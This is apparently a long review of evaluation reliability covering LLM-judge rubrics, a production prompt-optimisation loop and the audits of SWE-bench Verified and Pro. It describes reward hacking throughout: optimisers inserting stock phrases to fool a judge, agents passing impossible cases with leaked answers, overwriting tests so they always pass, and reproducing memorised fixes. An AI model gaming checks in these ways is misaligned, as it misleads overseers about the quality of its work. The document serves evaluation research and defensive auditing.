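In up to seven rounds, this raised average accuracy at picking the better answer from 70.1% to 77.1% on nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, average accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the sets it was lower than with the original rubrics. That version resembles the free review of the security rubrics, where Opus also had to predict what might go wrong.

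These gains may not carry over to pass rates, because an unnecessary criterion can lower the pass rate without changing which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a correct reply meets all four criteria in the shop's rubric and an incorrect one meets three. If a reviser adds a pointless criterion that neither reply meets, the scores become 4/5 and 3/5. The correct reply still ranks higher, but it now fails if passing requires every criterion. The attacks also test only whether bad answers pass. Yang and colleagues have a model review each revision to protect the valid criteria, but they don't check that good answers still get full marks.

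In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), human expertise still made a much larger difference. *RubricBench* compared judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, using either rubrics the judges wrote themselves or rubrics experts wrote from the instructions, without seeing the answers. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the experts'. Across seven judges, the experts' rubrics added 22 to 28 percentage points. Extra rounds of refinement did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

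One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary outputs. The result also shows that experts can write useful criteria before seeing any answers, even if they would later want to refine them.

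### Measuring the quality of a rubric

A team can also look for weak criteria directly. Autorubric, an open-source tool (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), has the judge assess each criterion in a separate call and reports the judge's reliability on each one. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels for factual accuracy 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. For response length it matched them 81% of the time, but it recognised 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. A single overall score would not have shown this weakness. A language model produced the reference labels, so they are weaker evidence than labels from people.

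Without reference labels, the tool can only measure how well judges agree. On 931 criteria for research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 28% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, and on 14% to 15% for criteria about depth or listing items. A team could start by rereading the analysis criteria. But as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge, consistency can't establish that a rubric measures the right thing. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, in *Learning to Judge*, found that models apply their own rubrics consistently, though less reliably when the task depends on facts or specialist knowledge.

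Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure a rubric without grading any outputs. One of their measures is the content validity ratio, which comes from educational and workplace testing. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number of "essential" votes. If four of five panel members call a criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The panel here consists of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5.

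To test their measures, Aich and colleagues introduced eight kinds of fault into 60 expert-written rubrics, for instance by deleting, duplicating or merging criteria. A simple classifier identified the fault from the changes in 17 measures 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the rubrics. The classifier had an advantage because it was given each measure's change from the undamaged rubric, while Claude was given only one version of the rubric. Some of the measures can also mislead. For example, merging several criteria into one raised the average relevance score, even though it makes a rubric harder to apply.

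The researchers also checked whether the original experts had given the most weight to the most important criteria. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel rated less essential. The experts may have chosen poor weights, or GPT-5.5's votes may not reflect what matters in their work. To find out, someone would have to ask people who do that work to grade some outputs.

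## A production loop that optimised prompts against a faulty evaluator

Unlike the models that revised the security rubrics, a model in an automated prompt-optimisation loop is given a score to improve. The model rewrites a prompt, the harness scores the new version, and the program keeps it if the score has not dropped. Errors in the harness then affect which prompts are kept as well as the scores themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of running such loops in production.

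The loops ran on ten suites, or sets of test cases. Two suites cover commercial contracts (100 and 47 cases), seven check contract clauses against company policies (9 to 19 cases each), and one rates the code in 54 software directories. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the agents and judges belong to one model family. Outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the system is not public.

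### How the loop works

The loop might start with a prompt that tells an agent how to decide whether a contract clause breaks company policy. A coordinating agent runs the prompt on a set of training cases and passes the failures to a critic, a model that diagnoses what went wrong. Another model, the optimiser, drafts a small change to the prompt. The coordinator runs mechanical checks on the draft, such as a limit on the number of edits. If the draft passes, a reviewer, also a language model, judges whether it is likely to help with new cases or only memorises old ones. The reviewer can't overrule the mechanical checks.

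The coordinator applies a change only if both the checks and the reviewer accept it, and then runs the training cases again. If S is the current prompt, p the change and R the pass rate on the training cases, the coordinator keeps the change only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

If the pass rate drops, the optimiser gets up to three attempts to repair the change, after which the coordinator restores the old prompt.

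In the contract and policy suites, R depends partly on a judge, which decides whether the agent's explanation matches a human reviewer's or whether a free-form answer meets a written requirement. A change that makes the judge's verdicts more favourable can therefore pass this last test without improving the agent.

A simpler loop revises a judge instead of an agent. The judge rates code from 1 to 5, the program compares its ratings with reference scores, and a model rewrites the judge's prompt to bring the two closer.

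### Faults in the judge and the scoring code

Wahi traces the failures to the judge, the scoring code, the labels and the optimiser. The judge was sometimes too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. At other times it was strict about the wrong thing. One agent flagged an illegal 36-month contract term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

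The scoring code also marked some correct answers as failures. To check whether an agent had flagged the right passage, it divided the number of words shared by the agent's passage and the reference passage by the number of words that appeared in either, and required a result of at least 0.5. If a human reviewer marks a 60-word provision and the agent quotes only the 24 words that matter, the result is 0.4 and the agent fails.

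In an early version of the loop that revises the code judge, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge replied in prose that contained none of the expected fields. The parser found no ratings and, instead of reporting an error, entered a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the reference scores) fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore chose the placeholder as the best rubric, and only a manual audit caught the mistake.

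A constant score can beat a real judge on this measure because most reference scores lie near the middle of the scale. Suppose people rate five directories 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 2, 5 and 4. The judge's errors are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1.0. Scoring every directory 3 gives errors of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.6, but doesn't distinguish between the directories. Comparing each new judge with a constant score would have exposed the empty rubric.

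The program should also have counted the replies it couldn't read. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one judge's replies contained no readable verdict. Ayyagari then forced the judges to use a fixed output format and set each run to stop if more than 1% of its replies were unreadable.

### How a wrong label removed correct rules

A program turned the contract reviewers' feedback into reference labels. If a record lacked a particular phrase, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had written in a comment that it broke the rules.

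One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge had the wrong label and counted the flag as an error. The loop then treated the flag as a failure to fix, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the agent match the labels more closely but perform worse at its task.

Wahi does not say how many labels were wrong or how far the score rose. Held-out cases would probably not have revealed the fault, because the same program would have made the same errors in labelling them, and deleting the rules would have raised the score on those cases too. Searching for labels that contradicted the reviewers' comments would have revealed it.

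A controlled experiment suggests that bad feedback can be worse than no feedback. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a model revise its answers to IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that code can check, such as a word limit. Given reports from a judge that lacked information it needed, the model fixed 90 violations but introduced 331 new ones. When it was told to revise without a report, it fixed 98 and introduced 56.

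### Stock phrases that raised the score

In another incident, which did not involve a wrong label, the optimiser exploited a weakness in a judge. In the policy suites, the judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's, and it relied heavily on certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change.

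Wahi's conclusion that the whole gain was camouflage may be too strong. The same kind of judge had also rejected correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes could be good explanations that the judge had wrongly failed before. Precision in finding problems can't settle this, since an agent can find the right problem and explain it badly. Someone would have to grade the explanations from both versions without knowing which version each came from.

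The two percentages may also have different denominators. In a suite of 9 to 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. If the figures come from one of the policy suites, the number of explanations graded differed between the two versions, and part of the change could come from which cases were counted. In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the author treats the incident more cautiously, as evidence of exploitation without a controlled estimate of how the score and real quality diverged.

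*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports controlled experiments with a standard prompt optimiser on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible objections to each link. The judge read the objections along with the chain, so a prompt could raise the score by telling the model to call every link valid. Across the tasks, optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted.

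These results show that a loop can find such tricks, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary loop would. The optimising models seemed unlikely to suggest any on their own, so in most runs Biddulph and Carroll told them to look for exploits.

The exploit was usually easy to spot in the finished prompt. When another model removed the passages responsible, the flawed score fell and the better measure rose. A team should therefore read what the optimiser has added before accepting a higher score. Most readers would be suspicious of an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed list of terms, for example. Reading the prompt won't catch every exploit, though, because some prompts encouraged one indirectly, and a model that already behaves badly can do so without any instruction.

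A judge from outside the loop provides another check. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents revising their own instructions learned to exploit a rubric for written reports, and an independent judge detected this. The researchers fixed the rubric by adding one check. Another judge then preferred the revised agents' reports to the original agents' reports in 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. An outside judge helps only if it doesn't share the evaluator's weakness, and judges often make the same mistakes.

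### Six rounds of revising the judge

The code suite is the only one where Wahi could compare a judge's scores with reference scores on the same scale. Over six rounds, the loop changed the judge's prompt and measured how often its score exactly matched the reference. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Mean absolute error |
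|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in frontend code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric stops helping, while a structural constraint works. Wahi argues that a judge that gives its score first is committed to that score and then makes up reasons for it. An output format that requires the rationale first prevents this.

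The exact matches are weak evidence for that conclusion. Round 6 matched exactly on three more directories than the original rubric did. A paired comparison uses only the directories where one version matched and the other didn't. In the best case for round 6, it gained three matches and lost none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, which is the two-sided p-value. Any other split with a net gain of three gives a larger p-value.

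The paper measures the gain from round 5 (42.6%) to round 6 (51.9%). This comparison isolates the effect of the new output order if nothing else changed, but round 5 had the lowest result of the six rounds and might have scored higher by chance on another set of directories. Even if round 6 gained five matches and lost none, p would be 0.06. The test also doesn't correct for round 6 being singled out only because it did best.

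Random variation in the judge's replies is probably a smaller problem. Ayyagari ran four judges repeatedly, keeping the version fixed and using the setting that should remove randomness. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark. At 10%, about five of the 54 scores would change, although some changes would cancel out. Wahi found that repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by one case at most. The larger uncertainty comes from having only 54 directories. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets because the usual formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Wilson's method gives an interval of 34% to 59% for the original rubric's agreement and 39% to 65% for round 6's.

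The lower mean absolute error is somewhat better evidence, since 0.57 is well below the other five results, but testing it would require the individual scores. The error could also have fallen because the judge moved its scores closer to the middle, as the parser did with its 3s. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that output order can shift a judge's whole scale. In one setting, GPT-4's average score for the same dialogues was 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first.

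The other rounds were too small to rule out a benefit from rubric changes. With 54 directories, an improvement of five percentage points would add fewer than three matches and could easily be missed. Rubric changes based on labelled examples did help in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*.

Putting the rationale first does not work reliably for other judges either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two small judges on medical and scientific answers. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate method in five of eight settings, although accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three larger models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found closer agreement with people when the judge gave its score first.

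Other studies compared judges with and without reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges did better without step-by-step reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring settings when the researchers averaged over the scores a judge might give. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons but had mixed effects on hard ones. Output order is easy to change, so a team can try both orders on its own labelled outputs.

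### A judge that fitted its tuning set

The reference scores are also uncertain, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The six rounds therefore mostly measure how well one model agrees with another. The 0.3-point gap may also understate the model's error, because it was calculated from the same scores that guided the tuning.

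The judge reached 80% exact agreement on a tuning set of 15 directories (12 of 15), but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54 (28 of 54). If the 54 include the tuning set, as they seem to, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The paper elsewhere gives the size of the tuning set as ten, which would make it 20 of the other 44, or 45%. Either way, the published drop from 80% to 52% understates the difference between directories the loop had used for tuning and those it hadn't.

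Overfitting is a likely cause, but the source of the labels also changed. The engineers scored the 15 directories and a model scored the rest, so a judge that had learned the engineers' standard could agree less with the model's scores because the model applied a different standard. If the engineers scored even 15 of the other directories, that would help to separate the two explanations.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner example, with human labels throughout, in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They repeatedly revised a prompt for judging whether generated sentences were faithful to their source data, testing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 labelled outputs. DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.555 on those outputs and 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. With the same prompt,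 Kimi K3 scored 0.712 on the tuning outputs and 0.711 on the held-out ones, so DeepSeek's drop was not simply due to harder outputs. The prompt seems to have fitted the mistakes DeepSeek made on the tuning set.

Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to data that contradict their prior knowledge, and the result depended on the judge. The measured loss of faithfulness was 0.177 points on a five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge but only 0.049 with Kimi, so using DeepSeek alone would have made a tiny effect look substantial.

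### Mechanical checks and their limits

Many of the loop's safeguards were responses to these incidents. The mechanical checks reject a change that adds more than one example, and usually one that makes more than two edits. They also reject text that tells the agent to use outside tools, and any change that breaks the prompt's format or alters the required output. The checks use almost no compute. In one run on the 100-case suite, drafting and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while running the cases took about 45 million.

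Over roughly fifty rounds of revision, the paper credits automatic safeguards with stopping or reversing 13 changes:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new text told the agent to use outside tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest run can pass | 1 |

This count makes the safeguards look stronger than they were. A person caught the placeholder, not an automatic check. The two changes with too many examples seem to have followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed three examples, while the check allowed only one. The six reversals were useful, and one undid a change after which the pass rate had fallen from 88.9% to 33.3%. But the reviewer had approved all six changes, which shows how little a model can tell about a prompt's effect by reading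 it.

The reviewer's approval can also be misleading, because the optimiser keeps the objections to a rejected draft and can try again up to three times. A draft that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be tailored to what this reviewer accepts. Wahi acknowledges the problem and limits the retries partly for this reason.

A mechanical check can stop a change that the reviewer approves, but the rule R(S + p) ≥ R(S) still depends on the judge and the labels. The stock phrases raised the judge's score, and deleting the tax rules improved agreement with the labels, so the rule would not have reversed either change. The other mechanical checks might not have stopped them either, because a short list of terms or a small deletion can stay within the edit limit and leave the output format unchanged.

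### Held-out cases

Before the first revision, the coordinator holds out a fixed set of cases for the whole run. The critic, optimiser and reviewer never see these cases, and the coordinator records only the overall pass rate on them. If the training score rises while the held-out score doesn't, the loop may be memorising its training cases.

The best result comes from the 100-case suite, which has 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi thinks the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence and calls this the only claim of generalisation that the evidence supports.

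The gains are nine of 81 training cases and two of 19 held-out cases. Each held-out case is worth 5.3 points, so a gain of two was the closest possible match to the training gain. Even if the change fixed two held-out cases and broke none, the paired test gives p = 0.5, so the result is compatible with a real improvement but is only weak evidence for one.

Most of the other held-out sets have only four to eight cases, so a single case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set. A change has to fix at least six held-out cases and break none to reach a p-value below 0.05. If it really fixes one case in ten, about 60 held-out cases are needed to get six fixes.

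Adding held-out cases would not make the score independent of the judge, because an explanation full of terms the judge scores highly would do well on new cases too. To find out whether the agent has improved, a team needs human grades or a different grader for at least some held-out outputs.

### Cases that no honest run can pass

On the 47-case contract suite, agents with access to stored answers scored 100%, while a clean run scored 68.1%. An accidental error in one reference label exposed the problem. The label required the agent to report an ordinary full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal rule violation. The agents had passed this case, although analysing the contract would not lead to that answer.

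Wahi now plants one such case, called a canary, in each suite. The shop's builders could add a task whose reference label is a refund of $61.37 for the $60 kettle. An agent that follows the policy will refund $60 and fail the task. If an agent refunds $61.37, the builders should look for a leak before they trust the run's other results.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applied the idea earlier to programming tests. It changed coding tasks to make their tests contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by exploiting the tests.

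The canary, an impossible case, can detect a leak that nobody anticipated, but it will miss an agent that uses stored answers selectively and fails the canary. It also can't detect stock phrases or wrong labels, since an agent can benefit from either without passing the canary. The builders should check the canary's result separately and not wait for a perfect total, because an agent with access to the answers might still fail another case.

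They should also keep the canary out of the optimiser's training cases. Otherwise, the critic will keep reporting it as a failure, and the optimiser may write a rule requiring strange refunds. Leaving the canary out of the published pass rate keeps it from lowering every accurate score.

Canaries can be faulty too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the impossible coding tasks to study cheating, had to drop 54 of 348 tasks in one group and 66 of 348 in another because the alterations had broken the test files. Some of the files no longer compiled, so an agent could fail those tasks even if it tried to cheat. Before relying on a canary, the builders can give its impossible answer directly to the grader and confirm that the answer passes.

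## Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A coding test can be faulty even when nobody has altered it. SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, take their tests from real software projects. In 2026 OpenAI audited both in turn and advised against using either.

### How the tests grade a code change

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each report, called an issue, comes with the code change that fixed it and the tests the project's developers added or edited alongside it. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own code change, or patch.

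The harness then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after the original fix and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm that their own fix worked, but other fixes may work too. One issue in Django, a web framework, describes a date field that crashes when someone submits a very large year, month or day. The test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That would stop the crash but fail the test.

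Tests can also check too little. If the tests for this issue tried only a large year, a patch that still crashed on a large month would pass.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI knew that the original benchmark had such problems, so in 2024 it had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task. That August it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and model developers soon reported their scores on it routinely. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

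The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails.
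- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the task had not asked for. The original fix to a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 tasks the engineers reviewed, not of all 500 in Verified. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The engineers did not review the other 362 tasks, so if their verdicts are right, at least 16% of Verified is faulty.

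Faults are probably rarer in the other 362 tasks, because a test that rejects most correct patches would usually have made o3 fail and put the task among the 138. Aggarwal and Hu's results for the whole benchmark fit this. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and the tests for all 500 tasks, and flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. They flagged 117 tasks (23%), including 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

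On tasks with known labels, the two models together flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the others. Correcting for these rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 22% to 23%. But the labelled tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for errors of all kinds, and now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

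Agents pass some of the 82 faulty tasks. If they could not, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. According to Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, the ten leading agents together solve 91% of Verified, so they must have passed about 35 or more of the 82. An agent can pass a faulty task by guessing the unstated detail, working it out from the surrounding code, or remembering it from training.

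### Evidence of memorised solutions

The issues and their fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1.

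OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. With some hints, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes, and Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

GPT-5 could see the fix and might have revealed it. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this, and people read the cases OpenAI published. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score, so they don't fully support OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. For an older model, StarCoder, Prathifkumar (2025) cites research that did measure the overlap and found 10.6% of Verified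 in the training data.

Memorisation makes narrow tests more harmful because the tests then favour models trained on the answer. A model that has memorised the name `get_annotation` can pass the pylint task, while a model that solves the problem independently will probably fail it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning of models had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from it.

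### The audit of Pro

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer, but they also come from the history of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks.

An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for each of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents that could run the tests and inspect the project's code examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

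Two of the audit's four categories, "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", are new names for the first audit's narrow and wide tests. The third covers tasks whose instructions point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The fourth is low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass, as in the example of tests that try only a large year. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

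The 30% estimate is also closer to a minimum than a full count, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged. The two reviews were not fully independent, since the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of the public tasks for overly strict tests alone, but nobody has measured how often the models wrongly flag sound Pro tasks.

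*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a stricter method to audit SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training agents. It accepted a fault only if it could be reproduced by running code. For an overly strict test, this meant writing an alternative fix and showing that the test rejected it. The audit concluded that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, have tests that reject correct fixes.

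On Pro, some models also copied the right fix from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. Better tests would not have stopped this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped Pro because of it in June 2026. To prevent such copying on Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks access to the internet.

### Why auditing failures is not enough

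OpenAI chose the 138 Verified tasks because a model often failed them. This makes the sample good for finding tests that reject correct patches but bad for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because tasks with weak tests are easier to pass and so are left out of the sample.

A sample of failed runs can't reveal false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents in these benchmarks operate websites and desktop programs. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on.

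They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, as when one agent correctly listed the five books a task asked for. The other seven involved broken tasks, such as one that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The estimate also varied by reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% according to one of the models to 20.2% according to one group of people.

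Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled failed runs by a variety of agents, while OpenAI selected tasks that one model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The gap between 15.3% and 59.4% therefore doesn't mean that coding benchmarks are four times as faulty.

Neither figure can show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall. If p is the recorded pass rate, a the share of recorded passes that are wrong, and b the share of recorded failures that are wrong, then

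true pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose the shop's harness records a pass rate of 60%, and an audit of the failures finds that 15% of them were really successes. The builders might raise the score to 66%. But if 10% of the recorded passes are also wrong, the true rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%, and the original score was right. To find the true rate, they have to check random samples of both passes and failures.

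### Looking for false passes

One simple way to find false passes is to run an agent that doesn't do the tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent that beat a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's airline tasks also passed 6% of the retail tasks. The grader checks some replies only for certain text, so an agent that pasted the whole database into its reply would pass a few more.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing the work by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the shape of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage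 points.

The checklist also helped find errors that made scores too low. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

*Veritas* (2026) tested 72 tasks from two benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. An agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks, but the official tests accepted some solutions that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

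The do-nothing agent can't help audit SWE-bench, because the first set of tests always fails on unchanged code. Researchers have written additional tests instead. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches that Verified had scored as passes. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote tests specifically to catch plausible but wrong patches, and concluded that about one in five of the passing patches from the 30 leading agents was wrong. Some of the new tests may be too strict, in which case some of the patches counted as wrong are correct.

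### Automated auditing

Because expert review is slow, several groups have tried to automate it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 inspect each task's instructions, tests and reference solution. The agent had to imagine five competent developers who could see only the instructions, and decide whether most of them would write a solution that passes the tests. It reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks, at about 60 cents per task.

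People then checked some of these reports and fully confirmed 41 of 56 major faults (73%) from 12 benchmarks. On Verified, where the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts, they confirmed 23 of 25 (92%). With only 25 reports, the 95% interval for the Verified rate runs from about 75% to 98%.

The auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, one of the command-line benchmarks, had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults, and the auditor found 14 of them.

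The number of faulty tasks depends heavily on the definition of a fault. Without the records of agents' attempts, the auditor reported major faults in 21 of the 500 Verified tasks (4%). It used that label only for tasks that developers could hardly pass without more information. Aggarwal and Hu's figure was 23%, and much of the difference is probably because they flagged a task if even one reasonable patch would fail.

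Scores rose when Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks. The leading Verified entry went from 79.2% to 84.1% without the tasks flagged for major faults, and to 90.8% when those flagged for minor faults were removed too. But removing hard tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty. For example, if an agent passes 390 of 500 tasks, including only 50 of 100 hard ones, removing those 100 raises its score from 78% to 85%. Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor was simply flagging tasks that the agents had failed, and found that on most benchmarks it also flagged a fair number that the agents had passed. This makes the flags more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from faulty tests.

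Re-grading the failed patches is a more direct test. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the tasks they had flagged, removing only requirements that the issue did not specify. The unfixed code still had to fail the loosened tests, and the original fix had to pass them. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones.

Since loosening any test will let more patches through, Aggarwal and Hu also made Claude loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones, most of them on five tasks. When Claude was free to leave the tests alone, it did not change the tests for any of the 79 tasks.

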